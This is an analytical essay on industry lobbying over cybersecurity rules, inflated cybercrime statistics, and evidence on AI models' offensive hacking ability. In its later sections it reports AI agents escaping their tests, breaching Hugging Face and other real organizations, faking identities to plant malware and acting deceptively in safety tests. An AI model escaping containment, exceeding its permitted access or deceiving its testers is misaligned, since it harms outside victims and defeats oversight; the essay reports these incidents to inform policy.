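The Chamber still opposed the bill. On July 31 it wrote to every senator that the new approach would probably create an "adversarial relationship" between business and government. It added that it might include the vote in its annual scorecard of legislators. Two days later a motion to end debate failed, with 52 senators in favor and 46 against. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-security measure fails to pass in Senate* (2012) reported that most Republicans and a few Democrats had blocked the bill. A second attempt in November failed 51 to 47. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid blamed the Chamber, according to The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*.

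Reid may have been right, but the votes don't prove that support for the bill collapsed under lobbying. The Senate had agreed by 84 to 11 to take up the bill a week before the August vote, but senators often vote to start debating a bill that they intend to change or block.

Anyone with a copy of the bill could have checked several of the Chamber's claims. The Chamber complained that the Senate had rushed the bill to the floor without a hearing. The July text was new, but it grew out of two bills that committees had already approved, after three and a half years of hearings and meetings. The Chamber also warned that companies could no longer send threat information straight to the National Security Agency. The sponsors replied in a letter to the Chamber, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, and pointed to the section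 of the bill that allowed it. They also quoted a 2011 white paper in which the Chamber had recommended incentives for voluntary security practices. Feinstein told the Senate in November that she had asked the Chamber for better wording on legal protection and received none, according to the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012).

The Chamber had one good point, about the word "voluntary". Section 103(g) of the revised bill provided that an agency that already regulated a sector's security "may adopt the cybersecurity practices as mandatory requirements". An agency that hadn't done so within a year would have to explain why to Congress. The section gave agencies no new powers, so they could require only what existing law already allowed, but it clearly pushed them to make the practices mandatory. The sponsors' side tended not to mention that pressure. The Business Roundtable,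 an association of chief executives, exaggerated in the other direction when it wrote, in its *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414*, that the bill gave agencies "broad new regulatory authorities".

Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and other technology firms and trade groups endorsed the revised bill, according to the sponsors' press release, *Major Information Technology, Software Companies, Industry Groups Support Cybersecurity Act, S.3414*. Microsoft praised its flexibility. These companies had little to lose, because the bill barred the government from treating a commercial IT product as critical infrastructure or dictating its design. Their customers would have had the new duties, and some would presumably have bought more security products to meet them.

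After the August vote, Senator Jay Rockefeller, another sponsor, wrote to the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies to ask for their views. About 300 answered. His staff reported in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of the Feedback on Cybersecurity from “Fortune 500” Companies* (2013) that very few opposed the bill outright and many supported a voluntary program. The companies commonly worried about inflexible practices, duplication of existing programs, and the confidentiality of what they told the government.

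The staff worked for the bill's sponsor, and a company writing to a powerful committee chairman has reason to sound agreeable. Next TV's *Sen. Commerce Staff* pointed out that the companies supported the program only if it stayed voluntary, which had always been the sticking point. Still, the replies are fairly good evidence that the Chamber took a harsher position than many large companies did.

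### What the voluntary framework achieved

In February 2013, President Obama responded to the bill's failure with an executive order directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to develop a voluntary framework with industry. NIST published it a year later. An organization using the framework reviews how well it can identify its risks, protect its systems, detect attacks, respond and recover. It then uses 108 more specific outcomes to compare its current security with its goals, and plans improvements.

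The U.S. Chamber of Commerce got much of what it had asked for. Its *Letter supporting S. 1353, the “Cybersecurity Act of 2013”* (July 2013) backed a bill to write NIST's role into law, and Congress passed a version in 2014. When the Federal Communications Commission later proposed privacy rules for broadband companies, the Chamber opposed them and cited the cooperative approach as the model to follow.

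It is hard to find out whether the framework made infrastructure safer, though the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has looked repeatedly. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (GAO, 2020), its staff interviewed 12 organizations, all of which used the framework at least partly and reported benefits. But *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (GAO, 2022) reports that by late 2021 the responsible agencies had determined how widely organizations used the framework in only three of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. For nine sectors, the agencies hadn't taken any steps to find out.

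The best data come from water utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency offered 264 of them a free security assessment, and 146 took part. On average, they had 38% of the recommended practices in place at first and 50% after two follow-up visits. That is real progress, but half of the practices were still missing, even among utilities that had volunteered for help. The visits may also have contributed more to the improvement than the framework did.

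Other agencies mostly struggled to get answers from companies. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food sector and got too few answers to use. By January 2025 it had concluded that nobody knew how much the framework had helped, partly because companies were unwilling to say. GAO then marked its recommendation to the department as implemented. The Treasury told GAO that it can't compel banks to answer. The Energy Department said in April 2026 that it relies on voluntary self-assessments and indirect signs, and by June it hadn't given GAO documents to back this up.

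Compulsory use didn't guarantee good security either. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use the framework, and a year later the White House budget office and DHS rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or high risk.

The White House concluded in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy that voluntary approaches had brought "meaningful improvements" but that the lack of requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes", as Lawfare reported. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Cybersecurity Strategy* also found uneven adoption. By then the government had started to impose rules. After criminals hacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, causing gasoline shortages, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to take specific security measures. Companies complained that the order was too prescriptive, and a year later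 the agency replaced much of it with goals that companies could meet in their own way. Ridge's prediction of rigid rules was partly right, but the agency fixed the problem fairly quickly.

Nobody can say whether the 2012 bill would have done better than the framework, because when the government made everything voluntary, it also lost information it would have needed to judge.

### The Pentagon's private accreditor

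Defense contractors already had compulsory security rules. By June 2020, about 95% of relevant Pentagon contracts included them, according to the 2022 GAO report. But in 2019 the department's inspector general had found that officials weren't consistently tracking whether contractors followed them. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check contractors before they could win certain work. Perkins Coie's *DoD's Cybersecurity Verification Regime* put the number of contractors at some 300,000.

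The Pentagon left the training and approval of assessors to the CMMC Accreditation Body, a new private organization with a volunteer board. Becoming an assessor could open new lines of business for a company, FedScoop reported, and only the Accreditation Body could approve assessors.

In 2020 the Accreditation Body advertised a "Partner Program" on its website. PubKGroup's *CMMC Board Offers Questionable “Partner Program,” But Quickly Backtracks* describes five levels of sponsorship, from bronze at $5,000 to diamond at $500,000. Sponsors could call themselves early supporters of the program and leaders in cybersecurity. Even bronze sponsors would be listed higher in the online marketplace where contractors looked for assessors and consultants, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CMMC accreditation body removes information on sponsorships, prompting DOD response on ‘transparency’*. The program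 had 50 bronze places and three diamond places, so the diamond level alone could have raised $1.5 million.

The Accreditation Body would then have had to decide whether to approve, and perhaps later discipline, companies that had paid it half a million dollars. Contractors searching the marketplace might also have mistaken a paid position for a sign of quality. Robert Metzger, a lawyer in Washington, told FedScoop that many people were "surprised and offended" by the scheme.

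Critics on LinkedIn almost immediately called the program "pay to play," according to BAI's *CMMC AB Proposes “Pay to Play” Program*, and the Accreditation Body took the page down. The board then voted out its chairman, Ty Schieber, and its head of communications, Mark Berman. Critics told PubKGroup that the two had pushed the program without the full board's approval (*CMMC Board Ousts Chairman and Other Top Member*).

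Besides the sponsorship conflicts, several board members of the Defense Department's cybersecurity accreditation partner were working as cybersecurity consultants in April 2021, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021). Critics said this gave them an unfair advantage in selling advice about the program they ran. The leadership said it was working on the problem.

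The Pentagon addressed these problems through a contract and later through regulation. The contract required the Accreditation Body to submit a plan for meeting ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for organizations that accredit assessors, which requires impartiality. The body also had to submit a conflict-of-interest and ethics plan covering the board, assessors and trainers for Pentagon review, Inside Cybersecurity reported. A federal rule of October 2024 made the standard and the ethics policies binding. The Pentagon also simplified the program in 2021, cutting its five levels to three and letting many contractors assess themselves. It began adding the certification requirement to new contracts in November 2025.

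None of this shows that the security requirements were bad. The Pentagon drew most of them from NIST, and the people with a conflict of interest didn't write them. Their financial interest was in who could check compliance. Anthropic's draft bill raised a similar question by proposing evaluators that developers would pay and that could certify themselves.

The Pentagon could have foreseen the problem before the sponsorship page appeared. It gave a new organization a monopoly over a valuable license. The people most likely to volunteer for its board were those who knew the subject best, and they were often consultants who could profit from the license.

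### The European cloud scheme

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a system of voluntary security certificates that would be valid in every member state. One of the first planned schemes, known as EUCS, was for cloud services. A cloud provider with a certificate wouldn't have to prove its security separately in France, Germany and Spain.

The dispute was about "sovereignty" requirements. Hoffmann and Eckhardt, in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, give the example of a duty to store data only in the EU. Drafts from 2022 and 2023 went further and would have reserved the highest level of certification for providers that had their headquarters in the EU and were beyond the reach of foreign law. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not easily have met that condition. A draft from March 2024 dropped it.

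Industry lobbied hard on both sides of the sovereignty requirements. In April 2024 Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Airbus and other European companies urged governments to keep the requirements. Some of these companies sell cloud services and would have gained protected customers. In June more than two dozen business groups, including several American chambers of commerce in Europe, argued that the certificate shouldn't discriminate against American providers. In 2025 the security industry association Eurosmart was still asking, in *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, for a "High+" level with non-technical requirements.

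The companies' arguments were better evidence of who was right than their positions, which an official could have predicted from where their headquarters were. American courts can order an American company to hand over data, even data stored abroad. Storing data in Frankfurt doesn't remove this risk if the provider is American, but choosing a European-owned provider reduces it. European ownership doesn't fix weak passwords or slow patching, though, and customers of any provider can avoid much of the legal risk by encrypting their data and keeping the only keys. The European companies were right that the risk was real, and the American side was right that it differed from what a security certificate normally measures.

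Governments had interests too. France already had a national certificate with sovereignty requirements, and under the Cybersecurity Act national schemes should normally end once a European one replaces them. A group of national experts was due to approve EUCS in June 2024, but the item came off the agenda the weekend before. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the European Commission hadn't yet explained whether member states could add their own requirements. It was still drafting that guidance in July, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain*.

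The deadlock may have suited both sides better than losing. French providers kept their national certificate, and American providers kept selling in the rest of Europe. Customers, who had no comparable lobby, went without a common certificate.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new version of the Cybersecurity Act. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that certification would rely only on technical criteria and leave out sovereignty as far as possible. Other parts of the new Act and a planned law on cloud computing would deal with foreign control. The Commission wrote in its *Cybersecurity package* that work on EUCS would resume and was "set up for a successful conclusion". In February a final draft was still pending, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity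 certification framework* (2026).

The American providers got much of what they wanted on the certificate, but the dispute over sovereignty has mostly moved to other laws. Certification has also been slow. The EU had adopted only one scheme since 2019, for general IT products, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*, and Taylor Wessing noted that it took 57 months. The Commission now wants a default 12-month deadline for drafting a scheme. A deadline wouldn't have settled the political argument over ownership, but it might have forced governments to decide it sooner.

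### Open-source software and the Cyber Resilience Act

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to make digital products secure and to fix flaws after selling them. The proposal exempted open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, if its developers supplied it outside a "commercial activity". But the Commission's explanation of that term included charging for technical support, which many open-source projects do to fund their work.

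Suppose three volunteers write a small program that encrypts messages, publish it for free, and earn €4,000 a year by answering companies' questions about it. A manufacturer builds the program into 100,000 home routers. Under the proposal, the volunteers could have counted as commercial suppliers, with much the same duties as the router company and fines of up to €15 million for breaking the main rules. They don't know who uses their program and have no contract with the router company. Their safest choice would have been to stop publishing it in Europe.

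Open-source organizations objected early to parts of the Cyber Resilience Act. In January 2023 OpenForum Europe, a think tank for open-source software, sent the Commission *The CRA and Open Source Software* (OpenForum Europe, 2023), with support from the Eclipse Foundation and others. The think tank supported the law's general goals but had "very serious concerns" about parts of the text. In April more than a dozen groups signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They pointed out that open-source software makes up over 70% of the software in digital products in Europe, and that their community had been underrepresented while the Commission wrote the law. They also warned of a "chilling effect" on development, according to Digital Watch's *Open source organisations*.

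In July, groups behind open-source website software, which they said powers over half of European websites, signed another letter, TYPO3's *Open Letter on the Significance of Free and Open Source Software* (2023). In September, just before the final negotiations, the Eclipse Foundation (2023) and others warned in a further letter that the law could leave small companies with fewer open-source projects to use and give large corporations more control over the rest.

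The negotiators reached a deal at the end of November. The text made clear that supplying open-source software isn't a commercial activity if its manufacturer doesn't monetize it, according to OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023). It also created the legal category of "open source steward" for foundations that support software used in commercial products. Stewards have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and don't face fines. The Eclipse Foundation (2023) wrote that negotiators had listened to the community and that the exclusion of open-source projects was vastly better.

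The groups had a stake in the correction because it spared foundations costs, and some of the foundations' members are large technology companies that profit from free code. But the router company still has to secure its product by checking the components it uses and fixing their flaws, and it can charge customers for the work.

The exemption has a drawback. In 2021 attackers around the world exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that volunteers maintained and thousands of companies had built into their products. Under the final law, nobody has to check such a tool before its developers publish it, so its security depends partly on whether the companies using it meet their own duties under the law. The main duties don't apply until December 2027, so it's too early to know whether companies will meet them.

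### Signs that were visible at the time

The documents in these cases make it unusually clear how advice changed a text. The sponsors of the 2012 bill made its standards voluntary, the Accreditation Body published its price list, and EU negotiators redefined "commercial activity". Statistical studies of comments cover many more rules but usually can't show why a particular sentence changed.

These four cases can't show how often industry advice is good or bad. All four became public fights, which is partly why the records exist. The cases also leave out private persuasion and influence gained through gifts, such as Microsoft's free security upgrades for federal agencies. If the open-source groups had been less organized, the drafting error might have become law, and few people would know that anyone could have corrected it.

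These cases suggest what an official could have looked for. The open-source groups identified the wording that caused the problem and explained how it would affect people who weren't selling anything. The Chamber mostly predicted how regulators would behave, and by Feinstein's account it wouldn't supply wording when she asked. An adviser who supplies wording may still have a stake in the outcome, as Anthropic did when it supplied a whole bill, but specific wording lets others check who would gain from it.

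How an objector responds to a concession also matters. The open-source groups welcomed the final text after negotiators fixed the definition. The Chamber opposed the voluntary bill almost as strongly as the mandatory one, and made much the same objections to bureaucracy. That suggests it would have opposed nearly any government standards, although section 103(g) gave it some reason to distrust the new version.

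Officials could also have asked who would be responsible for security if they followed the advice. After the open-source correction, the responsibility fell to manufacturers, who could afford it, while after the Chamber's victory it fell mostly to whoever volunteered. The technology companies that endorsed the 2012 bill supported duties for their customers but not for their own products, which is a pattern to watch for when AI developers recommend what hospitals and utilities should do.

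The cloud dispute is harder to judge because these signs don't separate the two sides. Both proposed specific requirements, described real problems, and stood to gain. Officials had to break the question into parts they could answer without trusting either side, such as which risks European ownership reduces and whether encryption would reduce them more cheaply.

The simplest protection would have been to make the results measurable. In 2012 Congress could have accepted the Chamber's argument for voluntary standards on the condition that companies report, confidentially if necessary, which practices they had adopted and what attacks they had suffered. Ridge opposed a duty to report incidents, so the Chamber would probably have refused. That refusal would have given Congress some reason to doubt the argument, because companies that expect voluntary standards to work have less reason to oppose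 reporting the results.

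## Is the threat as large as the sellers say

The sponsors of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 argued for it partly with figures from companies that sold security software. Senators Lieberman and Collins said that cybercrime cost $1 trillion a year. President Obama used the same number in 2009, in his first major speech on cybersecurity, and General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, repeated it in July 2012. The figure came from McAfee, which sold antivirus software to consumers and network security products to governments and power companies.

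### The trillion-dollar estimate

Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) traced the number for ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. In 2008 McAfee commissioned a report on data theft and put a public relations official, Sal Viveros, in charge. A marketing company surveyed about 1,000 technology executives around the world, and researchers at Purdue University analyzed the answers. The executives estimated that their companies had lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property that year. The report gave no worldwide total.

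McAfee put an estimate of $1 trillion in losses in its news release. Its technology, marketing and sales staff had multiplied the average loss in the survey by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. That method gives $1 trillion only if about 200,000 companies lost as much, on average, as the ones in the survey. McAfee didn't explain the method in public until ProPublica asked three years later.

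Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw a draft of the release a few days before publication and says she objected to the number. Viveros says Purdue never told McAfee that the data couldn't support the number. Eugene Spafford, who ran the Purdue center, was "really kind of appalled" when he saw the number in the news.

The White House cited the news release in a footnote to its 2009 cybersecurity review. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, told ProPublica she had been comfortable with the estimate because it seemed to come from Purdue. She stopped using it after looking into it and finding no proven method. Anyone on her staff could have caught the problem by searching the 31-page report for the number.

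Alexander also credited Symantec, another antivirus company, with an estimate that theft of intellectual property cost American companies $250 billion a year. Symantec had only repeated the figure, and its footnote cited the wrong source. The correct source was a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it hadn't developed the number and pointed to a Justice Department document that credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper from the US Chamber of Commerce, and the Chamber had credited the FBI.

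According to International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated*, a later CSIS study, also paid for by McAfee, put worldwide losses at roughly a third of $1 trillion. The researchers lowered the estimate despite McAfee's funding, but an early draft of the study's news release again used a number from the high end of their range.

Cybercrime may still have been a large problem. Victims often don't know that someone has copied their files, and companies that do know may keep quiet to protect their reputations. The true cost in 2008 could have been well above or below what officials believed, and they had no good way to tell.

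### One answer, a billion dollars

Surveys would give poor estimates of cybercrime losses even if no seller were involved. Florêncio and Herley, who both worked at Microsoft's research lab, explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011).

Schneier's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* quotes an example in which researchers ask 5,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each person surveyed stands for 40,000 people, so someone who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate.

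Suppose 50 other people in the survey really did lose $500 each. Their losses also total $25,000, so the correct estimate is $1 billion and the false claim doubles it. To cancel that one claim, all 50 real victims would have to report losing nothing. In an election poll, a mistaken answer counts as one vote, and mistakes in both directions roughly cancel out. Reported losses can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so big errors nearly always push the estimate up.

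This nearly happened to the Federal Trade Commission, which surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft in 2006 and estimated total losses at $15.6 billion. It had excluded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion, one because it didn't describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record.

A bigger survey doesn't necessarily give a more accurate estimate. If one person in 1,000 has suffered a certain kind of fraud, and one in 100 exaggerates or makes things up, false reports will outnumber true ones however many people are surveyed.

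Officials can spot the problem by comparing the average loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the average was $857 and the median $200, so a few people who reported very large losses accounted for most of the total. In their slides for the paper, Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any estimate published without its median. They conclude only that nobody has much idea how big cybercrime is, not that it is minor. McAfee's estimate depended on the same kind of multiplication, with each company in the survey standing for about 200 others.

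### Attacks that security companies don't write about

Security companies also publish reports on particular attacks, and researchers and officials rely on these for much of what they know. A company can describe real attacks accurately and still mislead readers by choosing which ones to report.

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security companies and 71 by independent research centers. Maschmeyer and colleagues suspected that companies would neglect attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and nonprofit groups, because such victims can't afford expensive protection. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, and 22 (4%) had one as their main subject.

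Commercial spyware appeared even less often in the commercial reports, eight of which tracked its use against particular targets. Citizen Lab, a university research group that investigates such attacks, found signs of government spyware systems in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018.

When the companies named a government behind an attack on civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centers attributed six such campaigns to those three governments and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

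Maschmeyer and colleagues also looked at commercial reports on APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Only 15 of the 57 reports mentioned civil society. Yet when one security company, SecureWorks, counted the targets of an APT28 email campaign, 36% were journalists, activists and nonprofits.

The independent reports aren't a fair sample either, as Maschmeyer and colleagues admit. Centers like Citizen Lab, which Maschmeyer's coauthor Deibert directs, look for attacks on civil society. The skew in commercial reports could also be innocent, because companies mostly see attacks on the customers whose networks they watch. But an official who reads only commercial reports would get the same distorted picture whatever the cause.

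AI developers probably have a similar blind spot. OpenAI can see criminals who use ChatGPT, but not those who run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a rented server. The Anthropic report that CSIS relied on describes attackers who used Anthropic's own model. Developers' reports can therefore prove that some attackers use AI, but they are a poor guide to how many do.

### Models are getting better at attacking

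Unlike McAfee, which made a claim about the size of the threat, AI developers now make one about time. When the signatories of the August 2026 letter warned of a limited window and a surge within months, they were claiming that AI models are getting better at attacking, that attacks are increasing, and that there is little time to act.

The first claim has strong support from people who don't sell AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

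AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

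That result has some limits. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal using the public version would have a harder time. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Ranges are also generally easier to attack than a well-run company, because they have no defensive software and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. A UK government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, cautions that we can learn little about real conditions from synthetic tests. Still, the ranges are a fair imitation of a small organization whose network nobody watches at night, as is the case at many water utilities and town governments.

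Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the first rate, models could complete tasks almost three times as long after a year, and at the second, almost six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, and AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

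Outside testers have also tried the models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results of FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which the model has to find unknown flaws in real systems and use them:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular is a security company that works with AI developers, so it is less independent than AISI. But it stressed that the model failed every Elite challenge, which a company trying to make the model look as dangerous as possible would be unlikely to do.

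AISI isn't perfectly neutral either. Its budget presumably depends on ministers continuing to think AI is dangerous, and it needs developers' cooperation to test models without safeguards. So far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. But AISI earns nothing when a hospital buys an AI defense, and it could easily have reported that the models failed if they had.

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that skeptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good objection to treating Mythos as uniquely dangerous, but not to the claim that models had improved, since it means two companies had built a model that good.

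OpenAI's assessment fits with these tests. *Path to Astra* classifies Astra as "Critical", the first of OpenAI's models to reach that level of cyber ability. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. The label is good advertising for OpenAI's security products, but the delay was a disadvantage for the company.

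### Are attacks increasing?

The evidence on attacks is much weaker. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But a recorded vulnerability means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, often so that the maker could fix it, not that anyone used it in an attack.

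Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has hardly changed. If it is steady, attackers are using about twice as many different flaws as before, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and 1.4% of last year's total is under 700. The number of victims may not have doubled, because one flaw in a popular product can let attackers into thousands of networks, while another may be useful against only one. Some of this year's flaws will also turn out to have been exploited after the count. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so a large total and a small exploited share both suit its business, though both figures may well be accurate.

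Counting AI-enabled attacks is harder still. A victim can see what an intruder did but usually can't tell whether a person or a model decided to do it. Sometimes there are clues. For example, the script used in the attack on American water systems looked AI-generated. Nobody has published a reliable count of AI-enabled attacks, so officials can't check whether they are rising or how fast.

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and investigate the attack, and found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

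Hugging Face could tell from the tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend that an agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agent used. Five days later OpenAI said the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Without that admission, the case could easily have been recorded as an attack by an unknown criminal with a powerful model, and AI companies could then have cited it as a reason to buy their products.

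On July 31, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported Anthropic's admission about its own tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described two more escapes that OpenAI disclosed on August 5 and an incident that AISI disclosed the same day. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online in AISI's test.

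AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and limited the agents' internet access. It also began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has no AI products to sell, so the profit motive can't be the whole reason testers were careless.

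These incidents are better evidence of what models can do than any simulation, because the agents got into real organizations that hadn't agreed to take part. They were also embarrassing to admit. But they aren't evidence that criminals are attacking more often, because the intruders in the best-documented autonomous attacks of that summer were the testers' own agents.

This does not show that criminals rarely use such agents, because developers keep detailed logs of their tests and face pressure to disclose what went wrong, while criminal groups keep quiet. An official can reasonably expect criminals to use any ability that is cheap and available, and $50 for a break-in is cheap. But that is a forecast based on the first claim, not a measurement of attacks.

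The methods in the Hugging Face case were also familiar. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy were new. Once the agent could run code, it relied mostly on exposed service credentials (the passwords programs use to log in to each other). The recommended fixes are to isolate systems that run untrusted code, give each program only the access it needs, make credentials expire quickly, and watch for programs that start behaving like intruders.

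### How long is the window?

The third claim is that defenders have only a short time to prepare. The developers' word is weak evidence for this, because they would gain from saying it whether or not it were true. AISI has measured a rough proxy for that time: how long open-weight models take to match the most capable models, which are closed. The developer of a closed model controls who uses it and can add safeguards or ban an abuser, but anyone can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

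AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. So "within months" is fair, though the estimate assumes that the recent jump in ability will be as easy to copy as earlier ones. Governments can also keep checking this themselves. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

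The AISI results look more like a delay that starts over with every new model than the single deadline the word "window" suggests. The window that opened with Mythos in April is closing about now, and the one for Astra has just opened. If so, one emergency purchase won't be enough, and a government needs to be able to respond to each new generation of models within a few months, whichever company built it.

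A window of four to seven months is also shorter than many government purchases take. By Lehane's figures, FedRAMP approval alone took 12 to 18 months. The developers are right that this is a reason to buy faster, but it is at least as good a reason to start with work that doesn't need a new contract.

On December 1, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models had changed the risk for every organization. It told IT teams to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In April, after testing Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had recommended regular updates, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. The NCSC sells no AI and sounds as worried as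 the companies that do, which is a good reason to take the threat seriously.

Some of its advice still helps sellers. Installing every urgent fix within hours is more than most small IT teams can do by hand now that the number of recorded flaws has doubled in a year, so they may well need to buy automation to keep up.

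## Do AI defenses work, and compared with what

A small IT team that buys an AI defense may never find out whether it works. Suppose a water utility has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and the product would halve it. The chance of going five years without a breach is 77% without the product and 88% with it. If the team initially thought the product was equally likely to work this well or to do nothing, five years without a breach should raise its confidence that the product works from 50% to only about 53%. A state that tracked 1,000 such utilities could tell more easily, because it would expect about 50 breaches a year if none of them had the product and 25 if all of them did.

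In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars. Suppose half of all security products are worth $100,000 to a buyer and the other half are worth nothing. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50,000. If a good product costs $70,000 to supply, its makers will lose money and leave the market, and only the worthless products will remain. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied this argument to computer security in a 2001 paper, "Why Information Security is Hard". In 2020 a group called Debate Security interviewed about 100 security and business leaders, the people who buy security technology, and roughly 90% thought it didn't work as well as it should.

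The problem is less severe for products that look for flaws in software, because an engineer can trigger a reported flaw, fix it, and check that the trigger no longer works. Products that watch a network for intruders are much harder to check. Nearly all the strong evidence for AI defenses is about finding and fixing flaws, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the same companies' intrusion detectors are equally good.

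### The AI Cyber Challenge

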